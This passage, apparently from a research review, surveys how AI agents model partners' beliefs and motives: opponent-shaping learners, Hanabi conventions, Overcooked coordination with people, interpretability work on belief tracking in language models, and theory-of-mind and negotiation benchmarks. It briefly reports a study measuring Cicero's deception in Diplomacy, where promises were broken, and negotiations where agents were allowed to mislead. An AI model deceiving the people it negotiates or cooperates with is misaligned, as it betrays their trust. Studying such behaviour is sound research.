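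Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, and the ordinary learners 20.8 per cent. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent scored −1.28 against an ordinary learner, which scored −1.54, so the benefit of LOLA did not depend on both agents using it.

These results relied on access to the opponent's parameters, which nobody has when the opponent is a person or a competitor's system. In a more complex game, two agents collected red and blue coins, and each lost points when the other took a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, the figure fell to about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected if they ignored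 colour.

LOLA also assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, much as a level-1 agent assumes that others are level 0. Two LOLA agents are therefore wrong about each other. *COLA* (2022), which tries to correct this inconsistency, calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *LOQA* (2024) lists several other fixes, including one that mixes LOLA with a more stable learning rule. Adding one more level does not help, since two LOLA agents both earned slightly less when one modelled the other as a LOLA agent.

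### Conventions in Hanabi

Agents can sometimes avoid the regress. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of hints to tell each other the colour or number of cards, and try to play each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A hint has a literal meaning, such as "this card is green", and may also have an implied one, because the player chose that hint over others.

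Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a public belief to interpret the implied meaning of moves. The public belief gives a probability for every hidden card based only on what all players can see, so every player can compute the same one. Before each move, everyone also knows the rule that the acting player will use to choose an action from their private view of the cards. After the move, all players rule out the private views that would have led to a different action. No player needs a separate estimate of what the others believe about anyone's beliefs. The method averaged 24.174 points with two players, and its beliefs had 40 per cent less uncertainty about hands than beliefs based only on the literal hints.

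But the players must share the same rules, down to the seed of their random number generator, and strangers have no such agreement. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) shows the problem in a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet. In self-play, where agents train with copies of themselves, some pairs learn that the light means "dog" and others that it means "cat". Players from different training runs therefore scored +10 or −10, depending on whether their codes matched. Letting Bob see the pet would have been safer, because it guaranteed a score of 5.

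Off-belief learning finds this safer solution. At the first level, an agent chooses the best action assuming that a random player made all past moves and that everyone will play as well as the agent does from now on. A random player's choices carry no implied meaning, so the agent relies only on literal facts, but it can still plan for a partner who will use them sensibly. Each later level interprets past moves as if an agent from the level below had made them, which adds inferences about the partner one step at a time.

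The table gives average two-player Hanabi scores. SAD is an earlier self-play method and uses different networks from the others. Other-play trains agents to avoid codes based on interchangeable labels such as colours. The human clone is a network trained to imitate the play in games from an online platform.

| Method | With itself | With a separately trained agent | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
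| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

SAD's agents score almost perfectly with themselves but very badly with agents from another run of the same method, so a high self-play score is little evidence of good teamwork with strangers. Most of the benefit of interpreting a partner's moves comes at level 2, and reasoning more deeply can lower the score. With an unfamiliar agent that relied on number hints, the score fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4, and in three-player games with the human clone, level 2 did best. According to behavioural studies cited by Hu and colleagues, people usually reason only a few levels deep, so a partner that reasons much further may read unintended meanings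 into their moves.

### Cooking with people

Self-play has produced programs that beat experts at Go, although they never met a human in training. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why this success does not carry over to cooperation. A program that planned for perfect play does better than it expected when an opponent makes a mistake, getting 7 points instead of 3 in their example. When a teammate makes a mistake, such a program can end up with the worst outcome, such as 1 point where it expected 8. Carroll and colleagues also mention the problem of private codes, such as Hanabi agents hinting "red" or "yellow" to show that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand.

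To test this, they built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained two networks to imitate human play, each on half of the data. One served as a training partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for a human in the tests. Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the first network did much better with the stand-in than the self-play agents did. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the upper pot and waited there while their partner filled the lower one. In another, they kept going round in one direction and bumping into their partner.

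Sixty people then each played with one of three agents. The agent trained with the human clone scored significantly higher overall than the two trained only with other agents, though it was clearly ahead in only three of the five kitchens and roughly level in the other two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the clone could not do.

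A poor human model can also be worse than none. In the two kitchens where planning was feasible, a planner with an exact model of its partner did well. But when it used one clone to predict the other, it got stuck in loops.

Carroll and colleagues raise another possible explanation for their results. The clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with it exposes an agent to more situations, and this variety might matter more than its resemblance to people. They think this unlikely, since training with a population of agents also adds variety and did not solve the problem. But their population may not have been varied enough. A later method, fictitious co-play, trains an agent with self-play partners from different runs and stages of training, so the partners vary in both skill and style. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) goes further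 by using a generative model to produce new partners, and a small amount of human data can steer the model towards human play.

Clones are also an unreliable basis for comparing these methods. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared clones with the people they imitate by how each pair divided the cooking and serving, and found that the clones covered only part of the range of human play. Tests with people avoid this problem. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 participants each played one round with each of six agents.

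### Cicero and the talking opponent

In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances in private, but only one can win, and nothing forces them to keep a promise. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, and planned its own in response. It then wrote messages to fit a set of intended moves for itself and the recipient. It reached human-level play in an online league.

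Cicero's win rate is a poor measure of how accurately it models the other players, because a strong planner can win by moving its pieces well even if its messages persuade few people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) measured persuasion and deception separately from the score, and found Cicero more successful at tactics than at cooperation. It compared each player's final orders with the orders the player first intended to give and with the moves discussed in the player's messages. A change of plans after a request suggests persuasion, and final orders that contradict a promise the player never intended to keep suggest deception.

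### Does coordination need a partner model?

World models for teams of agents also have trouble with unfamiliar partners. *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) groups most earlier systems into two approaches. Some, such as MARIE and GAWM (2025), pool information from all agents during training. Others, such as DCWMC (2025), let the agents exchange messages in a learned code.

MetaMind instead infers each teammate's goal and beliefs from its actions. An agent first learns to infer its own goal and beliefs from its own actions, where it knows the correct answers. It checks each inference by testing whether the inferred goal and beliefs would have produced the same actions. It then applies the same network to its teammates, combines the results into a single estimate of the team's situation, and plans 15 steps ahead. This is the simulationist approach that Cuzzolin recommends for unfamiliar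 people, since the agent assumes that others think as it does. Wang and colleagues prove that the method will identify a teammate's goal if the teammate's behaviour is close enough to the agent's own, compared with how much the agent's behaviour would vary between possible goals. The guarantee does not cover a teammate who pursues a familiar goal very differently from the agent.

The researchers tested MetaMind on small battles in the video game *StarCraft*, where a separate agent controls each unit and sees only part of the map. Partner inference made little difference when teams were fixed. MARIE, which has no such inference, won slightly more often on 4 of 13 maps, and MetaMind led by only a few percentage points on most of the others. The gap was much larger when the researchers replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from another training run. MetaMind then won 62.7 per cent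 of battles on average across eight maps, compared with 25.9 per cent for MARIE. DCWMC's coordination collapsed because the new agent used a different code.

Partner inference probably contributes less than this gap suggests. MetaMind and MARIE differ in other ways too, and MetaMind used a few battles with the new team to fine-tune its inferences. No people took part, and the replacements came from other runs of the same method, so they resembled their teammates far more than a person would.

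Several of these results support the objection that agents can coordinate well with no explicit partner model. A first-level off-belief agent draws no conclusions from its partner's choices, yet it scores almost 21 out of 25 with a separately trained agent. The best *Overcooked* agent trained with a human clone as its partner, but it made no separate estimate of what real people believed or wanted when it played with them. Its policy had become suited to the way people tend to play. The off-belief agent does assume that its partners will make good use of the facts they receive, but it assumes this of partners in general.

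The objection is strongest when the partner is familiar or the literal facts are enough. With the human clone in Hanabi, interpreting the partner's moves raised the score from 13.56 to 16.76, and in *StarCraft* the advantage appeared mainly when a teammate changed. An explicit model can also be used to answer questions that a policy alone cannot, such as what a teammate would do after learning that the plan had changed.

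All of this evidence comes from games with fixed rules and clear scores. Zhang and colleagues, who argue for joint physical and social models, point out that multi-agent learning often uses such simplified worlds, which leave out much of what shapes behaviour elsewhere. The scores also do not show whether a network designed without a partner model has formed one during training.

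## Do language models build a model of other minds inside?

A language model learns to predict the next word in text, and no designer builds in a place to record what Sally believes. It can still answer that she will look in the basket. Training may have produced an internal record of her belief, or the model may only have learned how Sally-Anne stories usually end, since its training text contains many of them. A right answer is consistent with both explanations. Failures on slightly altered stories don't settle the question either, because a model could track beliefs but do so unreliably. Researchers have therefore started to examine the computation inside the network.

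### Reading activations and changing them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers, called its activations. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the model computes the next token from the last token's vector.

Probing means training a simple classifier to read a variable from a model's activations. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. A statement about the pitcher's contents followed the story, and the probes had to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it. Probes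 on many attention heads could predict whether it was true. Most heads were useless for predicting Noor's belief, but probes on a small group in the middle layers were right more than 80 per cent of the time.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might never use it. A causal intervention tests whether it does by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations towards the pattern for "Noor believes this, but it is false", accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33 to 66 per cent, while accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95 to 85 per cent. A random push had no effect on false-belief accuracy, and a push based on Noor's belief alone did not help, even though probes could read that belief.

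Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, give a clearer example of the difference. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In one model, a probe on the activations at a colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word described the belief or reality. But the component that controlled which colour the model named did not distinguish between the two. Changing it affected answers about reality about 90 per cent as strongly as answers about Anna. A different component, at the end of the question, selected between belief and reality, so with the probe alone the researchers would have looked for the selection in the wrong place. When they removed the part of OLMo-2 that selects belief, the model's accuracy on belief questions fell from 96 per cent to zero.

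Interventions can also mislead. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), the same team warns that a flexible enough mapping can make any network appear to run any algorithm. In one test, a random intervention produced the predicted answer 58 per cent of the time, so only results above that rate count as evidence.

### How three models look up a belief

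In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a model gets from a story to an answer about a character's beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does, so the model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes is in the bottle and "unknown" when asked what he believes is in the cup. The researchers studied Llama-3-70B in most detail and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. They chose these models because, unlike most others they tried, these answered more than 80 per cent of such questions correctly.

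In this mechanism, called a lookback, the model makes two copies of an ID. One stays with a piece of information, and the other is kept elsewhere until the model needs it to retrieve that information. These ordering IDs mark each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story. To bind Bob, the bottle and the beer together, the model copies the IDs for Bob ("first character") and the bottle ("first object") to the token "beer", which also carries its own ID, "first drink".

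When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, copies of their IDs move to the last token. Attention heads match these copies with the label on "beer" and retrieve "first drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback. A second step, the answer lookback, uses "first drink" to retrieve the word "beer".

The most convincing test of this account was to replace the activations at the last token with those from another story. In the original story, the first drink was beer, and the right answer to the question about Carla's cup was "coffee". The other story introduced Carla and her cup first and used new drinks, so the right answer there was "tea". Replacing activations after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 story pairs, so by then the last token held the answer itself. Replacing them between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", which is wrong in both stories.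 The lookback account predicts this, because those layers would hold only "first drink", which in the original story is beer. If they already held the answer word, the model would have answered "tea".

Other interventions located the earlier steps. The researchers replaced the activations of the two drinks with those from a version of the story with the events in reverse order. This sent the lookup to the wrong drink, most reliably at layers 33 to 38. Swapping the IDs of the characters and objects had little effect, because both copies of these IDs changed together. When the researchers held the drinks' activations fixed, so that only one copy changed, the answer switched to the other drink.

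A third lookback handles visibility. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should know that the cup contains coffee. The model creates a visibility ID at that sentence, and later tokens use a copy of it to retrieve information about Carla, probably her ordering ID, though two-character stories are too simple to confirm this. To test the visibility lookback, the team took activations from a story in which one character could see the other and put them into one in which nobody could. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. At layers 10 to 23, replacing the activations at the visibility sentence was enough, and after layer 31, replacing those at the question and answer tokens was enough. Between layers 24 and 31, the team had to replace both, as expected if two copies of an ID have to match.

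None of the characters in these stories holds a false belief; they either know the truth or don't know. Prakash and colleagues found similar steps at similar layers in a separate set of stories that does include false beliefs, but they call this evidence preliminary, and the activations encoded the information along different directions. When they tested stories with three characters, all three models did well if no character could see another, but none was consistently correct in the version where characters could see others.

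### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

The binding and answer lookbacks are not specific to minds. In principle, the same lookup could answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?" *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) tested whether language models use a separate mechanism for false beliefs. In its example, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves, and then the truck moves. Her belief is now out of date, and so is a photograph taken before the move. The third case, after beliefs and photographs, was a list in the programming language Python. A separate copy of a list keeps its old values when the original changes, while a second name for the same list shows the new ones.

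In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same attention heads handled beliefs, photographs and code. One group, mainly in layers 29 to 35, registered whether the belief, photograph or copy differed from the present facts, and a later group retrieved the answer. The pattern of effects across heads correlated at 0.90 between beliefs and code and at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. The researchers then extracted the signal for "out of date" from photograph stories and added it while the model answered belief questions. This signal shifted the answers slightly more than the one from belief stories did, and the signal from code had 75 per cent of the effect. Transfer to photograph and code questions was weaker, at 23 to 68 per cent.

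The companion paper by Steele and colleagues supports this, because a component trained to control answers about one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, also controlled answers about beliefs and the past. People seem to differ from the models, since a region of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Many neuroscientists take this as a sign of specialised machinery for reasoning about beliefs.

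*Mechanist* (2026), which used an AI system to search for mechanisms, offers some evidence that language models handle world knowledge, personal beliefs and beliefs attributed to others in separate parts. It identified different attention heads for each and confirmed their roles by disabling them. This is compatible with the finding of Sahin and colleagues, who looked at one kind of computation in two models and did not rule out additional parts specific to beliefs.

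A general mechanism can still keep the separate record of Sally's belief that the false-belief test requires. But a social world model must also predict that Alice, if she wants lunch and hears that the truck has moved, may walk to the new street. A photograph doesn't change with new information or guide action, so a mechanism that treats her belief like one covers only a small part of what such a model needs.

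### Disabling the units for theory of mind

*On Emergent Social World Models* looked for mechanisms shared by theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning. It first tested 48 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. Accuracy on the two correlated at 0.68 across models. This is weak evidence of shared mechanisms on its own, because larger models tend to do better at most things. However, theory-of-mind accuracy predicted pragmatics accuracy better than general language scores did.

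The researchers then used functional localization, a method from brain imaging. It compares activity during stories that require a certain ability with activity during similar stories that do not, and selects the units that respond most differently. They used four sets of stories:

| Set | What the stories involve |
|---|---|
| Latent beliefs | Where will Tom look for keys that somebody moved? Control stories include one about an outdated bus schedule. |
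| Game beliefs | A glitch cuts Nora's offer to Ben to one euro. What does he believe about her? The control question asks how much he receives. |
| Communicative intent | Is a remark literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless? |
| Moral intent | Who is responsible for a decision, given what they intended? |

The researchers set the selected units, at most 1 per cent of the total, to zero in 20 models. Average accuracy across models and story sets fell on both theory of mind and pragmatics, and it fell more than when they disabled the same number of the least responsive units. Scores on grammar and basic inference did not clearly fall.

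The researchers call this "suggestive" support for shared mechanisms, and their caution is justified. They had predicted that disabling the units would harm pragmatics more than general language ability, but the estimated difference was too uncertain to confirm this. Only the units identified with the two belief sets clearly mattered more than the control units. Those identified with the communicative-intent set did not, although that set should be the most relevant to pragmatics. Disabling the units also impaired entity tracking (keeping track of objects and their states in a text), so the shared mechanisms may not be specific to minds. GPT-5 wrote the stories from brain-imaging materials, and nobody has checked that the new versions activate the same brain regions in people, which adds some uncertainty.

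Sahin and colleagues' results suggest another problem with the method. An outdated bus schedule differs from the present facts, just as Tom's belief does. If the models detect both with the same heads, comparing the two kinds of story will tend to cancel out the mechanism that solves the false-belief test.

### Larger models and relationships

These studies of belief use short, regular stories and open models well behind the frontier. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, studied a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they identified directions for 171 emotions in the model's activations. In dialogues, the model used one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly unrelated set for the other speaker's. It used the same two sets for users, the assistant and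 invented characters.

When a text mentioned a person again, the representation of that person's emotion became active again, which resembles a lookback. The team also searched for a constant record of each character's emotion. One probe was 39 to 83 per cent accurate across five kinds of dialogue, where guessing would give 7 per cent. But in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. Adding emotion directions changed the model's preferences and behaviour. For example, adding the "hostile" direction to the description of an activity made the model less likely to choose it. This shows that the representations affect Claude's behaviour, but not that Claude uses them to predict what other people will do.

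There is much less work on relationships. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026) compares the activations of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on stories with high and low trustworthiness, and uses probes to detect the difference. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) compares psychological theories of trust with how a language model arranges related concepts, and finds some mismatches. One theory links benevolence to trust, for example, but the model's activations did not reflect this link. Neither paper shows that a model represents Ben's trust in Ana separately from Ana's trust in Ben. None of the studies in this section tests whether a model represents who has authority over whom, or what a group expects of its members.

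### When a model has the information but does not act on it

A model may represent a belief and still fail to use it. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Changing one component always changed the colour the model reported, but never who it said should get the object. A different component controlled the recipient. The separation was less complete in a second model, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient in about half of cases. A model could therefore report correctly that Ben thinks the folder is in "Projects" and still plan as if he knew it had moved.

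The early results from Zhu and colleagues show a similar gap. The intervention that doubled accuracy on questions about false beliefs raised accuracy at predicting the person's next action only from 30 to 41 per cent. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that can state what someone believes do not always act accordingly. It adds that representations of other people's beliefs become more reliable as models get larger and are trained to follow instructions, but that irrelevant details in the prompt can change them.

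A network that serves as a social world model also has to update beliefs repeatedly. Sahin and colleagues have proposed but not yet run a test in which a character sees an object move and later hears, wrongly, that it is still in the old place. The visibility lookback adds what a character saw to that character's beliefs, but the stories used to study it contain no second change, so they don't test whether the model would revise a belief it had already attributed to someone.

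## How well do current systems read beliefs and motives?

The strongest language models now correctly answer most written questions about what a character believes or feels, and on one recent set of stories they did better than people. They are much less reliable when they have to act on what a partner knows, or use an exchange of offers to work out what the other side wants. Researchers disagree mostly about what a correct test answer proves.

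### From Sally-Anne to conversations

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 false-belief tasks and suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in them without anyone training for it. His study appeared in 2024, but Tomer Ullman had already responded to an early version in 2023, showing that models began to fail when he made small changes to such stories. In one changed story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", but the bag is transparent, so anyone looking at it can see the popcorn. The model still answered that the character would expect chocolate. Also in 2023, Kim and colleagues introduced FANToM, which uses conversations instead of stories. Some participants lack information that others have, so a model has to keep track of who heard what.

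Researchers still use these tests, but the scores have become a poor way to rank models. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, most of them small or cheap, on 11,117 questions from nine benchmarks. On the FANToM questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023 scored 77.6 per cent and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna scored 72.2. The older model was also slightly ahead on average across all nine benchmarks, with 71.6 per cent against 70.9. The older model probably does not understand people better. The FANToM questions had two options each, so guessing would give 50 per cent, and a difference of a few points may reflect how a model handles the format.

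### Where story tests still catch strong models out

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adapts a much wider range of tasks from psychology. It includes 46 types of task, with 8,513 items in Chinese and English, and tests 22 models released from July 2023 to late 2025. The Llama 2 models from 2023 scored 45 to 55 per cent on its four-option questions, while the best models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80 per cent. Most results for emotions, desires and non-literal language were between 80 and 95 per cent.

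On questions about perception, such as what another person can see from where they are standing, the models' median score was about 20 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The human annotators agreed with each other on all of these questions. GPT-5.1 scored 96 per cent on stories about hidden emotions but 62 per cent on the see-know task, which tests whether a model can judge what someone knows from what they have perceived. Children usually master this task before they understand hidden emotions. Tong and colleagues take the reversed order as a sign that models learn to imitate theory of mind from patterns in text.

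The results don't fully support that conclusion. The models had to answer with a letter, without working through the problem first. Some of the perception tasks also require spatial reasoning from a written description, so a model could fail them by losing track of where things are, even if it understands that people see different things from different places.

Newer models do better on another set of stories. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tells each story in several parts and gives credit for a story only if the model answers every question about it correctly. On text alone, Claude Opus 4.7 got 93.2 per cent of stories right and GPT-5.4 got 87.5 per cent, compared with 76.1 per cent for people. On the stories about perception, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.7 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 100 per cent.

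The hardest stories combine a second-order belief with a desire. For example, Leo asks his mother for a red race car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot. She does not hear him. The race cars are sold out, so she buys the robot and apologises that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. A model has to infer that Leo thinks she heard him to explain why he is surprised when he opens the bag. Claude Opus 4.7 got 57.1 per cent of such stories right and GPT-5.4 got 47.6. People got only 25 per cent right, so failing these stories does not show that a model lacks an ability people have. The scores are also unstable. Adding illustrations reduced Claude's score to 28.6 per cent, although the text already contained all the necessary information, and the percentages are consistent with a set of only 21 stories.

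### Acting on what a partner knows

In *Position: Theory of mind benchmarks are broken for large language models* (2024), Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind (answering questions about a mind) from functional theory of mind (adapting to one). A model that reports Ben's belief correctly but plans as if he knew the truth has only the literal kind. Three benchmarks from 2026 are designed to measure the functional kind, although their definitions of it differ slightly.

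*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu et al., 2026) tests both kinds on the same tasks. Several agents share a simulated house, each with private information and limited ways to communicate. One agent may know which object the team needs, while only another can enter the room where it is. The team succeeds if it brings the house into the required state. Afterwards, each agent answers questions such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. Before using a task, the researchers try it with all private information revealed to every agent, and discard it if the agents still fail. This removes tasks that are hard only because of the need to move around and handle objects.

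On the harder half of the benchmark, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, but on average they answered 45 per cent of the belief questions correctly. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but cannot reliably use that information. The results for single attempts make this conclusion less clear. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the models.

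| Model | Standard: tasks | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

On the standard tasks, the two Gemini models did better at acting than at answering the belief questions. Those questions come from each task's goal, so they differ between the standard and hard halves, and they seem to have been easier in the hard half. The score of zero is unsurprising with so few tasks. The percentages imply that each half of the table covers only 40, and if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 6.7 per cent of the time would succeed three times in a row on about one task in 3,300. The generator that produced the hard tasks also worked mainly from examples that GPT-5.4 and two other models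 had failed. Even so, agents had managed these tasks when they had full information, and success rates of 3 to 7 per cent without it are very low.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests models with a word game they are unlikely to have met in training. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word without communicating. They need what game theorists call a Schelling point, an option that stands out to both of them. In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what, which the instructions explain to both players.

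| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It relates to both professions |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It relates to neither profession |

Fourteen models played ten scenarios under each condition, with three versions of the instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game where at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most other models succeeded in about 20 to 30 per cent of games. When neither knew, most succeeded in 10 to 30 per cent of games if the instructions told them to think about the other player's knowledge. Without that hint, they almost never succeeded, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled. Two players choosing at random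 would both pick the expected word about 6 per cent of the time.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage in finding the intended word. Most of its competitors were open models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the gap is weak evidence about other leading models. The expected answer is also debatable when neither player knows the other's profession. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list could guess that the other player is a surgeon, and "stitches" would then be a reasonable choice. Rocca and colleagues plan to test people, which would show whether "bicycle" stands out to them.

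*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp et al., 2026) uses real conversations from counselling, emotional support and appeals for charity. In one task, 14 models read part of a conversation and chose the best of four descriptions of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. Most got at least 80 per cent right, though trust was particularly difficult. In the other, the models saw only a full description of the speaker's mental state and chose which of four continuations came next. Most scored around or below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro reached about 83 per cent.

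A score well below chance suggests that the wrong options misled the models, which is plausible because the researchers designed those options to resemble the real continuation. People also found many of the questions difficult. The researchers kept only 54.3 per cent of the questions after human checks, partly because the checkers disagreed. An expert then reportedly scored 100 per cent on 20 questions, but someone with a true accuracy of about 86 per cent could also get a perfect score on so few. Gemini 3 Pro may therefore be close to expert level.

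Weaker models improved by up to 76 points when they were given Gemini's reasoning. They may have learned from it how to make the inference, or it may have revealed the answer. Accuracy also rose steadily as the researchers restored more of the conversation, which a real assistant would normally have. Choosing among recorded continuations is easier than forecasting the reply to a message the assistant might send.

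### A negotiation with known preferences

A negotiator can misread the other side and still reach an agreement, and the transcript may look sensible. To detect such misreadings, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, set up 160 negotiations in which they knew both sides' exact preferences. Agents from two families of language models negotiated job offers and supplier contracts. Each deal covered five issues with five options each, and each agent had a private table of how many points each option was worth to it.

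The two sides wanted opposite outcomes on one issue and cared about it equally. Two other issues mattered more to one side than to the other, so the agents could gain by trading concessions. On a fourth issue, both wanted the same outcome and only had to notice this, as when an employer and a candidate both prefer an early start date. The fifth issue mattered little to either. The agents were told to describe their priorities truthfully in half of the negotiations and were free to mislead in the other half.

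The agents reached agreement in 96.2 per cent of negotiations, after about six turns on average. Five issues with five outcomes each allow 3,125 deals, few enough for the researchers to score every one. A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The table compares the agents' deals with a deal picked at random from those both sides would accept.

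| Measure | Agents | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Share of possible joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best outcome on the issue where both sides agree | 23.4% | 24.8% |

Pareto optimality is a strict standard, because a small mistake on a minor issue is enough to miss it. The last row is more revealing, because the agents did no better than chance at getting the best outcome on the shared issue, even though neither side had to give anything up for it. Deception explains little of this, since they lost 19.5 per cent of the joint value when told to be honest and 21.6 per cent when free to mislead. Psychologists have repeatedly found that human negotiators make the same mistake of assuming a conflict where none exists. The audit had no human participants, so it cannot show whether the models were worse than people.

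The researchers then ran 2,880 probes on the fixed transcripts. In each, a single reader model received a transcript and a private table of points, and had to report what the other side wanted. In the standard version, it took the place of one of the negotiators. It named the partner's top priority correctly 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It identified the shared issue in 36.9 per cent of cases, and its estimates of the lowest score the partner would accept were wrong by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. Its average confidence was almost the same whether it had the priority right (0.54) or wrong (0.52).

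To find out where the errors came from, Li and colleagues had the model read the transcripts as an outsider with its own stake in such deals. They changed the outsider's table of points but not the partner's words or offers. The model correctly named the partner's top priority 66.6 per cent of the time when the outsider's table matched the partner's, and 51.6 per cent when it was the inverse. A model that relied only on the transcript would give the same answer both times, so the 15.0-point difference measures projection, the tendency to assume that others want what one wants oneself.

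An outsider with neither table was right 53.8 per cent of the time. Most of the 15-point difference therefore arises because the matching table inflates accuracy, and only about two points arise because the inverse table lowers it. Projection can easily go unnoticed in a benchmark whose characters have similar preferences. Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for people with similar and opposed interests.

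Other irrelevant changes had less effect. Rewriting the partner's messages in an assertive rather than an accommodating tone raised accuracy on the top priority by 5.3 points. Describing the partner as senior rather than junior didn't change that accuracy, but it raised the reader's estimate of the partner's minimum acceptable score by 1.1 points.

In the last set of probes, the reader had to say what the partner believed about the reader's priorities. Its answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5 per cent of the time, even though those beliefs were correct in only 51.2 per cent of cases. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents follow the conversation better than they understand the partner's mind. But the same model answered for both sides from the same transcript, which may explain some of the agreement.

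Li and colleagues do not name the two model families or the reader, so it is unclear how these models compare with today's strongest. Projection ranged from 13.8 to 17.5 points across pairings of model families and roles. This shows that the effect does not depend on which model wrote the transcript, but another reader might project less. A stronger model might find more of the evidence in the partner's offers, and its own interests should then affect its reading less. Giving the same frozen transcripts to other models would test this directly.

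The link between reading a partner accurately and getting a good deal is also uncertain. In the half of negotiations where the reader was more accurate, 26.7 per cent of deals had the best outcome on the shared issue, compared with 18.8 per cent in the other half. The total value lost was almost the same, at 20.0 and 21.3 per cent. The researchers did not vary accuracy, so some transcripts may have been clearer and easier to negotiate from.

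### Inferring a motive from one side of the story

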